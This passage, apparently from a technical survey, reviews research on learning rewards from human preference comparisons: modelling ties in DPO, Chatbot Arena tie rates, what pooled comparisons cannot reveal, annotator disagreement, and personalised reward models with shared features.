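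Ordinary DPO does not model ties, and developers usually drop them. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs of similar quality and trained only on pairs in which one response was clearly better. They tested whether discarding ties is necessary. For translation from Chinese and French into English, they had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of how close a translation is to a reference. They used the best and worst translations as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair. For summaries of Reddit posts, they first trained a model with ordinary DPO and then treated the pair with the smallest reward difference for each post as tied.

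Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the slightly better response treated as the winner, made the translations and summaries worse at nearly every distance from the reference model. With the Rao–Kupper or Davidson loss, models trained with the same pairs performed about as well as ordinary DPO without ties and stayed closer to the reference model.

They also checked whether the trained models could tell clear pairs from tied ones among new translations. The table gives the share of pairs that each model classified correctly, with the weakest drift penalty they tried:

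| Training | Clear pairs | Tied pairs | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, clear pairs only | 87% | 33% | 60% |
| Ordinary DPO, ties added | 72% | 62% | 67% |
| Rao–Kupper loss | 75% | 72% | 73% |
| Davidson loss | 80% | 68% | 74% |

(The first three rows use the Rao–Kupper rule for what counts as a tie, and the last uses Davidson's.)

Dropping ties also causes a problem that the earlier arithmetic leaves out. That arithmetic used exact proportions for a single pair, so it could only show whether the estimate was biased. But a network trained only on clear pairs gets no examples of nearly equal responses. On tied pairs, the model in the first row, which was trained without ties, almost always gave one response a probability near 1 of being better. Its reward differences on those pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper loss and 2.0 for Davidson's.

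The translation test was easy in some respects. Each clear pair came from the extremes of 32 attempts, and each tied pair was the closest two. The test left out pairs with moderate differences, which real annotators often see. Chen and colleagues also fixed the tie parameters in advance instead of estimating them from data, setting them so that equally good responses tie half the time.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, also from 2024, used the Rao–Kupper model in two ways. The first was to correct for the lack of ties in a dataset by adjusting the reward difference during training, which offsets the shrinkage from forced choices. On Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of more than 160,000 comparisons, the correction raised a very small model's accuracy at predicting choices from 53.3% to 60.4%. Excluding ties, a larger model trained with the correction beat one trained with ordinary DPO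 in 55.8% of comparisons with Llama 3 as the judge and 53.7% with Qwen2. The best setting was $\theta=5$, at which equally good responses tie two times in three. That is hard to reconcile with the few ties the researchers found when they looked for them in the same dataset. The gain may therefore come from having any offset at all rather than from modelling ties better.

The second use required actual ties. The researchers had no dataset with ties labelled by people, so they used Llama 3 and Qwen2 to judge whether the two responses in each pair were equally good. Llama 3 labelled 847 pairs as ties and Qwen2 labelled 3,553, about 0.5% and 2% of the total. Because so few ties would hardly affect training, the researchers built smaller datasets with a larger share of them. The advantage of the tie-aware loss over ordinary DPO grew with that share and was clearest when every pair was a tie. But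 in such a dataset the recorded winners are close to arbitrary, so ordinary DPO has almost nothing to learn from and is easy to outperform.

Neither set of experiments used ties declared by people. The experiments show that the losses work as intended on pairs that are close according to a metric or a model, but not whether they also work on pairs that annotators marked "no preference".

### How often people declare ties

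On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people compare answers from two language models and can call a tie. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, analysed 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes each. The median tie rate was 11.4%, and one pair in ten had a rate above 22.9%. Among closely matched models, where the winner took at most 60% of the decided votes, the median was 21.1%. Across all the pairs, the correlation between tie rate and margin of victory was −0.575. The 21.1% is rough because only six pairs were closely matched, but ties tended to be more common when the margin was smaller, as both tie models predict.

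The data provide little evidence about which statistical model is better. If evenly matched models tie 21% of the time, Davidson's formula predicts about 17% ties at the median margin (82% of decided votes for the winner), and Rao and Kupper's predicts about 15%. Both are above the 11.4% that Lee found. Rao and Kupper's is closer, but with so few close pairs the gap could be due to chance.

These votes also compare models rather than fixed responses, since almost every vote on a pair of models concerned a different prompt. Two models could be evenly matched because their answers are alike, which would produce many ties, or because each is clearly better on half the prompts, which would produce none. Lee's correlation suggests that the first happens often enough to show up in the totals, but it doesn't measure how likely a person is to declare a tie between two given responses.

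Lee dropped the ties in the main analysis, on the grounds that they don't show which model is better and can only dilute the votes that do. Splitting them instead reduced the margin at the 10th percentile from 0.133 to 0.105, where the margin is the winner's share of the votes minus one half. That raises the number of votes needed to detect the difference by about 60%. (Another part of the analysis gives 0.082 for the first of these margins, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

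Rao and Kupper argued nearly the opposite in 1967, that a model without ties does not use all the information in the "no preference" answers. A tie between P and Q does not show which is better, but it is evidence that they are close. Lee was asking a different question, namely which of two language models wins, and had hundreds of decided votes for each pair. A developer training a reward model often has a single comparison per response, and if it is a tie and the developer drops it, the data contain no record of what the annotator thought of those two responses.

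BigCodeArena, a similar platform for code, lets people who don't pick a winner choose "Tie" or "Both Bad". A "Both Bad" vote gives information about how good the two answers are as well as how close they are, but a model based only on differences in reward can't use the information about quality.

### Ties on single factors

Two whole responses can tie because their differences on separate factors balance out or because the responses are alike. A developer could find out which by asking for a verdict on each factor. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin, October 2026) presents a model for such verdicts.

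The method builds its list of factors from scratch. A language model compares each pair of texts and identifies the factors on which they differ and which text is stronger on each. A second language model merges different wordings of the same factor into a shared list. Each pair then has one of three outcomes on every factor: the first text is stronger, the second is stronger, or the first model didn't mention the factor, which takes the place of a tie.

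Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the two texts' scores on factor $k$. The judge mentions the factor with probability

$$\Pr(\text{mentioned})=\sigma\big(\log(2\cosh\Delta_k)+\gamma_k\big),$$

and, having mentioned it, calls the first text stronger with probability $\sigma(\Delta_k+b)$. The function $\log(2\cosh\Delta_k)$ is a smooth version of the absolute difference, so the judge mentions a factor more often when the texts differ more on it. The parameter $\gamma_k$ is the judge's general readiness to mention that factor, and $b$ is a bias towards whichever text comes first. If both $\gamma_k$ and $b$ are zero, the judge stays silent 33% of the time when the scores are equal, 24% when they differ by 1, and 5% when they differ by 3.

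This model would be exactly Davidson's for each factor, with a tie parameter of $e^{-\gamma_k}$, if the first formula used $\Delta_k/2$ instead of $\Delta_k$ and there were no position bias. These differences make the training loss non-convex, whereas the losses of both classical models are convex. Arnaudo and colleagues prove that a good solution still exists near the true scores, but only for a single factor and when the judge compares every pair of texts at least once.

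On the rice question, a good judge who compares P with R would call P more accurate and R more cautious, and wouldn't mention brevity. From this and Cy's overall tie, the developer can infer that Cy's weights on accuracy and caution balance. If the judge had mentioned nothing, the developer couldn't have learned anything about Cy's weights from the same tie.

To test the method, Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a software job and planted 16 relevant factors in them, such as years of experience. The method recovered all 16 and cost $3.45. Giving GPT-5.4 all the letters at once and asking it for the factors recovered 13 and cost $0.26. Using several language-model calls to score the letters directly on the factors from the pairwise comparisons also recovered all 16, so the tie model did not explain the better recovery. It did help to keep the factors separate. Of the 21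 factors it retained, 16 tracked a single planted factor, compared with 14 when language models scored the same 21.

Arnaudo and colleagues fitted a related model to school essays. The judge had to pick the better essay and name the factors on which that essay was ahead. Using the score differences improved predictions of which factors the judge would name by between 3% and 23%, compared with using only how often it named each one. The judge's silence about a factor was therefore only mildly informative, since most of the variation in what a judge mentions comes from habit or chance.

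The main model estimates how texts score on each factor, not how much anyone cares about the factors. The essay model does estimate each factor's importance, from how widely that factor's scores spread when they are used to explain the overall verdicts. But it requires one essay to be preferred, so it can't use an overall tie like Cy's. Language models gave all the verdicts in these experiments. Arnaudo and colleagues suggest that their approach would suit any rater who mentions only what stands out, which could include people. But a person who never mentions brevity may not care about it. $\gamma_k$ would then have to differ from person to person, and it would partly measure each person's weights.

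## What pooled comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose Ana always picks the response she values more. Each choice shows which side of a line in the weight triangle her weights are on, but not how far they are from it. The weights (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) and (0.51, 0.30, 0.19) lead to the same choices among all eight responses that all-or-nothing scores allow, yet P beats Q by 0.96 under the first set and by 0.02 under the second.

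Responses with intermediate scores add more lines and leave a smaller region. They still can't show how much Ana cares about the answers overall, because multiplying all her weights by ten changes none of her choices.

### Strength of preference from consistency

Oddly, the developer can learn more if Ana chooses partly at random. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of a choice (the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses) equal the choice sharpness times the difference in reward. The more consistently she chooses, the larger the difference must be. With a sharpness of 10 and a blank response that has no merit at all, three comparisons are enough to find her weights:

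| Comparison | Ana picks the first | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| P or the blank response | 99.8% | 6 |
| R or the blank response | 95.3% | 3 |
| Q or R | 73.1% | 1 |

The two responses in each row differ on a single factor, so the log-odds are her sharpness times that factor's weight. Since her weights sum to 1, the log-odds sum to her sharpness, 10. Dividing each by 10 gives her weights: 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

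This takes a lot of data, because Ana picks the blank response over P only about once in 400 tries. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* stresses that a single comparison carries little information, and uses active learning to pick the questions that should reveal the most.

It also requires the right model of Ana's mistakes. Suppose she clicks the wrong button 2% of the time and the developer doesn't allow for it. The log-odds fall to about 3.8, 2.7 and 1.0, and her estimated weights become 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13. The slips lower the log-odds most where she is nearly certain, which makes her look almost indifferent between P and Q.

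Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, object to inferring the strength of a preference from choice frequencies. Nearly everyone would prefer a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with one, and accurate health information to dangerous advice. Because the choice frequencies are about the same, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two improvements about the same size. They add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair, so there is no frequency to measure. A model can partly make up for this by using features that responses share, but the two improvements would still look equally large.

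### Two populations with the same votes

Suppose three people compare P with Q and the developer doesn't record who gave which answer. One of them, Eva, has weights of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The other two have Ben's weights. Eva prefers P by 0.6, and each of the others prefers Q by 0.1, so P is better by 0.13 on average.

If everyone's sharpness is 20, Eva picks P practically every time and the other two pick it 12% of the time. P therefore wins only 41% of the comparisons. Three identical people with a weight of about 0.491 on accuracy would produce the same figure:

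| Population | Margins of P over Q | Average margin | P wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva and two people like Ben | 0.6, −0.1, −0.1 | 0.13 | 41% |
| Three identical people | −0.018 each | −0.018 | 41% |

P has the higher average in the first population and Q in the second, but the developer couldn't tell from any number of anonymous comparisons of P with Q which population they came from. The strength of Eva's preference has little effect on the total because she can't pick P more than 100% of the time, and she would pick it almost as often if her margin were only 0.3.

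Adding R helps a little. In the first population, P beats R 92% of the time and Q beats R 90% of the time. Three identical people who matched the 41% and the 92% would pick Q over R 94% of the time, so three identical people can't match all three figures. The developer could conclude that people differ, or that the choice model is wrong, but would still need to work out who wants what.

### The general results

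Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, ask when a developer can learn the average reward across different types of people. They choose the average because comparisons determine each person's rewards only up to an added constant. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted averages rank responses the same way whatever these constants are. A rule that maximises the reward of the worst-off person does depend on the constants, since adding 100 to all of one person's rewards can change who is worst off. They weight everyone equally, but say that how to combine people's rewards is a social and policy question as well as a technical one.

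Their Proposition 5.1 shows that, without information about the annotators, no algorithm can learn how the responses rank by average reward. The result applies whenever there are at least two responses and two types of people, and the probability of a choice varies continuously with the difference in reward. To count as learning, the algorithm only has to beat chance by some fixed amount, after a number of comparisons that may depend on the average rewards but not on how rewards vary between people.

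One of their proofs works by dilution:

1. Start with a population in which everyone prefers P by 2, with sharpness included. P wins 88% of the time.
2. Make nine people in ten indifferent and multiply the preference of the tenth by ten. The average is still 2, but P now wins only 55% of the time.
3. Continue until one person in a thousand prefers P by 2,000. P wins 50.05% of the time.
4. Do the same with a population that prefers Q by 2. Q's share also falls to 50.05%.

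However many comparisons the developer collects, some diluted population produces data that look like coin flips, whichever response is better on average. An algorithm can't use such data to pick the better response more reliably than chance.

The proof relies on a few people with enormous rewards. It wouldn't work if everyone's weights summed to 1 and everyone had the same known sharpness, because nobody could then prefer P by more than that sharpness. But Eva's example meets both conditions, and the average still can't be recovered from comparisons of P and Q alone.

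Shirali and colleagues credit an earlier version of the result to Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who proved it for two responses and two types of people who never choose at random. In that case the data contain only the share of people who prefer each response. Among Eva and the two others, P would get a third of the votes whether Eva's margin was 0.6 or 0.06.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) extended the result to two annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model. Even with unlimited data, any algorithm's error in estimating the average rewards can be arbitrarily large. Suppose a response wins two thirds of its comparisons. If both annotators pick it 67% of the time, its average advantage is 0.69. If one picks it 97% of the time and the other 37%, the pooled share is the same but the average advantage is 1.41. As the first annotator gets closer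 to certainty, the average advantage grows without limit. Procaccia and colleagues note that this doesn't contradict other researchers' more positive results, which require sufficiently many alternatives.

### What a pooled reward model measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, with enough data, a pooled reward model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. Each response's score is the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative from the dataset, so the ranking depends on which alternatives the developer included. Shirali and colleagues prove that direct preference optimisation also ranks responses this way.

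In Eva's population, the pooled ranking puts Q first if P, Q and R appear equally often. With everyone's preferences unchanged, P comes first if R makes up more than about 80% of the responses, because P beats R slightly more often than Q does. In an example by Shirali and colleagues with larger differences between people, raising one response's share of the dataset from 2% to 4% reverses the order of the other two.

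In another example, one type of person strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Medium summaries have the lowest average reward, 1 compared with 1.33 for each of the others, but the highest Borda count. They win only 50.3% of their comparisons with either alternative, but a ranking doesn't show how small that margin is.

Shirali and colleagues tested how often the choice of alternatives matters by estimating rewards for groups of respondents to 1,519 questions from 19 Pew surveys. Changing how often each answer option appeared as an alternative could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions (20%) and the top option for 136. The respondents were answering survey questions rather than comparing texts, and the rewards are model estimates, but the problem can arise without an unusual population.

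### Asking how much better

The results so far are about disagreement between people, but Whitfill and Slocum argue that yes-or-no preferences leave out important information even when there is only one person to please. They consider a developer who wants the best available model across all prompts. Suppose one candidate corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another has slightly better style on two prompts. The second wins two comparisons out of three. If correcting the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style 0.2, the developer should choose the first. If all three improvements are worth the same, the developer should choose the second. The comparisons are identical in both cases, so any algorithm that uses only comparisons gets one of them wrong.

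Whitfill and Slocum prove that, however large the dataset, no algorithm using only such comparisons can pick the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of available models. Training does involve trade-offs between examples. When they tracked 100 validation examples during direct preference optimisation, the overall loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the examples ended higher than it started.

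They propose asking annotators what they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. The reward model then learns to predict this amount by minimising squared error. Five annotators gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took about 6–10% longer than an ordinary comparison. In one case, the worse response to a question about data structures was just "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, and the recorded value of getting a proper answer instead was 6.34. In another, both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately, and the value was 0.13.

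A model trained on the payments predicted payments on new examples with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on ordinary comparisons. This is some evidence that the payments contain a signal, but the model trained on them also learns their scale, which could account for part of the improvement. Whitfill and Slocum also report better results on benchmarks such as Arena-Hard.

Their other argument against Bradley–Terry is weaker. They found that the payments didn't follow a logistic distribution, and took this as evidence against the model. But the model assumes a logistic distribution for the random error in a single comparison, and the distribution of payments combines thousands of different pairs.

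The usual objection to cardinal feedback is that people use scales differently. A payment of $5 means less to a rich annotator than to a poor one, and these annotators weren't spending real money, so some may have tended to give larger numbers. Whitfill and Slocum divide each annotator's payments by the standard deviation of that annotator's payments, because multiplying a reward by a constant doesn't change which model is best. This is true for one person, but multiplying several people's rewards by different constants can change which model has the highest average reward.

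Suppose Eva would pay $6 for P over Q, and each of the other two would pay $1 for Q over P. The average favours P, but it switches to Q if the correction shrinks Eva's payments by more than a factor of three relative to the others'. Whether the developer should shrink them depends on why they are large, and the standard deviation doesn't show whether Eva feels strongly or habitually names high prices. Any correction for individual rating scales has to assume something about how much people have at stake relative to one another. Making everyone's weights sum to 1, for example, assumes that everyone has the same total amount at stake.

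### Majorities that go in a circle

With three or more responses, pooled votes can even contradict one another. Take three responses with these scores:

| Response | Accuracy | Caution | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| *b* | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Three annotators follow the lexicographic rule, and each one's factor ranking is a rotation of the others':

| Factor ranking | Response ranking |
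|---|---|
| Accuracy, caution, brevity | *a*, *c*, *b* |
| Caution, brevity, accuracy | *b*, *a*, *c* |
| Brevity, accuracy, caution | *c*, *b*, *a* |

The annotators prefer *a* to *c*, *c* to *b*, and *b* to *a*, each by two votes to one. Each annotator is consistent, so this cycle comes from pooling their votes, whereas Tversky's cycles arise within one person. The cycle can also occur without strict priority. Three people who give their first, second and third factors Ana's weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 would rank the responses in the same way.

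*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) uses the same two-thirds majorities to show why no single reward fits. Under Bradley–Terry, a response that wins two thirds of the time must have a reward log 2 (about 0.69) higher than the response it beats. The three differences around the circle would then add up to about 2.08, but they must sum to zero because the circle ends at the response where it started. The closest fit gives all three responses the same reward and so predicts an even split for every pair.

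That fit is wrong about every majority preference, but it may still match the responses' average values. With Ana's weights rotated among the three people, each response is worth 0.75 to one person, 0.40 to another and 0.35 to the third, an average of 0.5.

A reward model can also hide the cycle, because it gives the same score to two responses with the same internal description. Suppose the description doesn't distinguish *a* from *c*. Two thirds of the annotators prefer *b* to *a*, and two thirds prefer *c* to *b*, so *b* appears to tie with the merged pair. The model then can't represent the cycle or the majority preference for *a* over *c*.

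Dong and colleagues split a reward model's excess loss, meaning its loss beyond that of a perfect predictor of the pooled shares, into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \tilde p)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\tilde p \,\|\, \sigma(\Delta r))\big].$$

Here $\bar p$ is the true share of annotators who prefer one response to the other, $\tilde p$ is that share averaged over all pairs with the same description, and $\sigma(\Delta r)$ is the model's prediction. The first term measures what the description leaves out, and the second measures how badly a single reward fits what remains. In the example, merging *a* and *c* moves the entire loss from the second term to the first without changing the total.

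They tested this on simulated annotators and on real preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. As the descriptions became more detailed, the first term fell and the second rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. However, a model can always leave the additional detail unused, so more detail can't raise its total loss if it fits the data as well as possible. The theorem that predicts a trade-off gives only a lower bound, for rewards that stay within certain limits. The intermediate minimum may therefore come from such limits or from imperfect fitting rather than from the cycles themselves.

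### Information that would help

The simplest addition is a second answer from the same person. The developer only needs to know that both answers came from one annotator, not who that annotator is. Eva's population and the three identical people both choose P 41% of the time. But if each person compares P and Q twice, both answers are P 34% of the time in Eva's population and 17% of the time among the identical people.

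Shirali and colleagues prove that linked answers like these can be used to estimate how much rewards vary between people, which standard estimators can't do from anonymous data. They use the estimate to correct direct preference optimisation. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in reward and $V$ is its variance across people, the predicted share of votes becomes

$$\sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,V.$$

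In a simulation with three types of people, ordinary training favoured a compromise between them, and the correction moved the model towards the options with the highest average reward. But the formula is an approximation for people who differ only moderately. For Eva's population it predicts a share of about −0.22 for P, which is impossible.

With more information, the developer can use an exact method. If one person of each type judges every pair and the developer keeps only the unanimous verdicts, the log-odds of those verdicts equal the sum of everyone's differences in reward. In Eva's population, all three people agree in only 1.4% of cases, and in those cases they choose P 99.97% of the time, consistent with the average reward. The method discards the other 98.6% of cases, and this waste is hard to avoid. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any training loss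 that works directly on the language model and reliably finds the best average policy has to ignore every split verdict.

The researchers tested the method on a public dataset that they had relabelled using three simulated types of annotator, who preferred long, short and medium-length texts. The reward model's agreement with the true average rose from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get enough unanimous verdicts, they resampled the simulated annotators' answers until all three agreed, which a developer couldn't do with real people. They suggest a more practical alternative of training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the scores.

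Annotator identifiers make that possible, since a developer who knows which answers came from Ben can fit his weights separately. However, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, note that splitting the data by person leaves little data for each one. People also aren't always consistent from one occasion to the next. A usually timid driver may drive more aggressively when in a hurry.

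One proposed solution is to collect longer rankings. Suppose half the annotators rank three responses *a*, *b*, *c* and the other half rank them *c*, *b*, *a*. Every pair splits evenly, just as it would if everyone answered at random. But complete rankings would show only two of the six possible orders, while random answers would produce all six equally often.

Myers and colleagues assume that each ranking comes from one of $M$ reward functions, and that the annotator then ranks the responses according to the Plackett–Luce model. The developer doesn't know which reward function produced which ranking. Building on a theorem by Zhao and others, they show that rankings of $K$ responses are enough to recover all the reward functions and how common each one is, apart from exceptional cases, if

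$$M \le \left\lfloor \frac{K-2}{2} \right\rfloor !$$

Rankings of six responses are therefore enough to identify two reward functions, and rankings of eight are enough to identify six. Shorter rankings may also work, but there are known counterexamples for pairs. The result assumes unlimited data and that people follow the model.

Ouyang and colleagues collected some rankings long enough to contain this information, but discarded it by splitting the rankings into pairs and scoring each pair separately.

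### Error or legitimate difference

Everything above treats the annotators' different weights as something to recover, but a developer could also regard Ben's choice of Q as a mistake. His vote would be the same whether he made a mistake by missing the wrong figure in Q, or noticed it and still preferred Q because he valued the warning and the brevity more.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked at how often each of these happens. They used two datasets with several annotators per pair, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Leaving out cases where everyone's preference was slight or absent, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of MultiPref's pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2's. (The original release of HelpSteer2 had removed the examples with the most disagreement.) The researchers then read samples of these cases and recorded the causes, often more than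 one per case. The most common were:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Most of these look like differences in weights or in how people read the request. The samples were small, and the researchers inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Even so, carelessness is unlikely to explain most disagreement.

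Standard reward models don't represent this disagreement well. Zhang and colleagues trained one on the combined HelpSteer2 scores, which run from 1 to 5. On average, it scored the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 0.86 apart when most called a tie, and 1.22 apart when they disagreed. The researchers describe the gap for disagreement as similar to the gap for agreement, though it is about halfway between the other two. When annotators had strong preferences in opposite directions, the gap was 1.34. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each response identified contested pairs better, scoring 0.16 higher on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

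Whether a developer should preserve such disagreement depends on what the annotators are there to do. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles:

- **Extension.** Annotators apply the designers' own judgement to cases the designers have no time for. If the designers would have chosen P, Ben's answer is noise and they can overrule him.
- **Evidence.** Annotators help to establish a fact. If the fact is how long rice keeps, a majority of competent judges is a reasonable guide. If it is what the public thinks of the two responses, the split itself is the finding, and replacing it with a majority verdict would misreport it.
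- **Authority.** Annotators have a say because they represent the people the system affects. Ben's answer then counts even if the designers disagree with it and he makes no claim to be correct.

The annotators' roles also affect whom to hire and how to check their work. Agreement between annotators is a sensible test of quality if they are extending the designers' judgement or establishing a fact about rice, but it makes little sense if they represent a population that disagrees. In that case the annotators should be a random or representative sample, and Coyne thinks the designers must also have agreed to be bound by the result. Majority rule is then a natural starting point, but it needs a moral argument, particularly if the same minority keeps losing.

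Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. For the rice question, a developer could ask food-safety experts whether the figure is right and treat their answers as evidence. A representative group could settle how much a warning should count relative to a correct figure. One of Coyne's sample instructions asks annotators directly, as representatives of their community, how they would weigh helpfulness against harmfulness. A single vote between P and Q instead combines an annotator's weights with their knowledge of rice.

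## Personalised reward models built on shared features

According to *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025), a separate reward model for each annotator would typically need thousands of comparisons per person. This team and two others proposed nearly the same solution at about the same time. One network computes the same features of a response for everybody, and people differ only in the weights they give those features.

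### Training the features and the weights together

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, train such a model as follows:

1. They label every comparison with an identifier for the annotator who made it. An arbitrary number is enough.
2. They build the reward model in the usual way, except that its last layer outputs $d$ numbers for each response instead of a single score. These numbers are the reward features.
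3. They give each annotator a list of $d$ weights.
4. They adjust the network and all the weights at once, so that the response an annotator chose tends to score higher under that annotator's own weights.

The reward for person $h$ is then

$$r_h(x,y)=\sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{h,k}\,\phi_k(x,y).$$

This is the weighted sum from the rice example, with learned features $\phi_k$ in place of the scores for accuracy, caution and brevity. The loss still comes from the Bradley–Terry model. Only Ben's comparisons directly affect his weights, but everyone's comparisons affect the features. Annotators don't have to explain what they care about.

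The developer has to choose the number of features, $d$. If $d$ is too small, the model can't express how people differ, and if it is too large, the model can turn into a separate reward model for each annotator, with features that are useless for anyone else.

Suppose half of an assistant's users are like Ana and half are like Ben, all with a choice sharpness of 10. If the assistant always gives P, users prefer it to Q about 57% of the time. If it personalises, giving P to users like Ana and Q to users like Ben, they prefer the response they get to the other one 81% of the time.

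### Fitting a new annotator's weights

When a new person arrives, the developer freezes the network and fits only that person's weights. The features are now fixed, so this is logistic regression, which has a convex loss. The loss in joint training is not guaranteed to be convex, because the weights multiply features that are also being learned.

Suppose the features happen to be accuracy, caution and brevity, and a new annotator, Finn, answers two questions. He prefers Q to P, and P to R. If he never makes mistakes and his weights sum to 1, each answer removes part of the weight triangle:

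| Finn's answer | What it implies | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|
| Q over P | Accuracy has less than half the weight | 75% |
| P over R | Accuracy has more weight than caution | 25% |

The remaining weights form a smaller triangle with corners at (0, 0, 1), (1/2, 0, 1/2) and (1/2, 1/2, 0). Ben's weights are inside it, but so are those of someone who cares about almost nothing except brevity. Brevity has the largest weight in two thirds of this triangle's area.

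Asking Finn to compare Q and R would be useless, since anyone who gives brevity a positive weight prefers Q. A better question compares P with a fourth response, S, which is short but has the wrong figure and no warning. If Finn prefers P, accuracy must outweigh brevity too, and only 8% of the triangle is left. The centre of that region is (0.44, 0.28, 0.28), fairly close to Ben's weights.

Logistic regression allows for annotators' mistakes, so it doesn't rule out any weights completely. With a sharpness of 10, the best fit to Finn's first two answers is about (0.31, 0, 0.69), which would produce both answers 94% of the time. Ben's weights would produce them only 53% of the time. The fit gives caution no weight, although nothing Finn said suggests that he doesn't care about it. The problem is worse if the weights don't have to sum to 1, because doubling them makes both answers more probable.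 They then grow without limit unless the developer penalises large weights.

### More annotators or more answers

Barreto and colleagues also ask how far a model's loss on its training data can differ from its loss on new people and new prompts. Let $m$ annotators give $n$ answers each, and scale the loss to lie between 0 and 1. For any one fixed model, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap is at most

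$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g+\sqrt{g^2+18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n}+V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right],\qquad g=\ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

$V_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of the loss across one person's answers, averaged over people. $V_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the average loss across people. Only $V_{\text{within}}$ is divided by $n$, the number of answers per person. Collecting more answers from the same annotators therefore shrinks the contribution of $V_{\text{within}}$ towards zero but leaves a constant in the bound. Increasing the number of annotators, $m$, drives the whole bound to zero at a rate of $1/\sqrt{m}$.

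For example, let the two variances be 0.04 and 0.01 and let $\delta$ be 5%:

| Annotators | Answers each | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.274 |
| 10 | Unlimited | 0.273 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.047 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.020 |

The first, third and fourth rows all use 1,000 answers. Ten people may be unusual, and asking them more questions only measures those same ten people more precisely. With 4,000 annotators giving one answer each, the bound halves again to 0.010.

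For a fixed budget, the bound is smallest when every answer comes from a newly drawn annotator. Barreto and colleagues accept that this may not be feasible and offer it as a guide. Following it literally would also defeat the purpose of personalisation, because if everybody answers once, the identifiers link no answers together and the data are effectively anonymous. The bound doesn't reflect this problem because it applies to a model that is already given, including its mapping from a person to their weights. It is therefore sensible to recruit many annotators but still ask each one enough questions to fit their weights.

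A second bound covers the model that training selects. It has the same form, with an extra term that grows with the logarithm of the number of essentially different models that training could choose from. Personalising increases that number and so enlarges the extra term. If everybody has the same preferences, personalising has no benefit, and the developer may need more data to reach the same accuracy. If people disagree, the best personalised model can have a much lower loss than the best pooled one, which may outweigh the larger term.

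### Tests with simulated annotators

The experiments used UltraFeedback, a public dataset of prompts and AI responses, with about 61,000 pairs for training and 985 for testing. The network was Gemma 1.1, a language model with 2 billion parameters. Barreto and colleagues simulated the annotators to control how much the annotators disagreed. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and the share of its words that were adverbs or synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated annotator liked or disliked each property and always chose the response that better fit those likes and dislikes overall. Between 20 and 100 annotators supplied the training data, and 500 others served as new users.

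With 60 training annotators and 32 learned features, accuracy on the new users' choices depended on how many answers they gave:

| Answers per new user | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

A pooled reward model got 62.6%. With five answers or fewer, then, personalising made the predictions worse. That is understandable, since 13 likes and dislikes allow 8,192 different people, and it takes at least 13 yes-or-no answers to tell them all apart. (The jump between five answers and ten is still oddly steep compared with the steps on either side.)

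Personalising the pooled model's last layer didn't help either. With ten answers per user it reached 62.9%, practically the same as with no personalisation. The network had learned its features from answers that weren't labelled by user, and those features evidently didn't capture what people disagreed about. Training small neural networks on top of a frozen model did worse than the pooled model even with 100 answers.

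The researchers also gave ten of a user's past choices to the large language models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro and asked them to predict the next. Both performed at chance. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the predictions depended on the models' default standard for a good answer, which has little to do with adverbs, rather than on the examples. When the researchers defined a user who cared only about helpfulness, the models predicted 62–64% of choices correctly, and the ten examples made hardly any difference.

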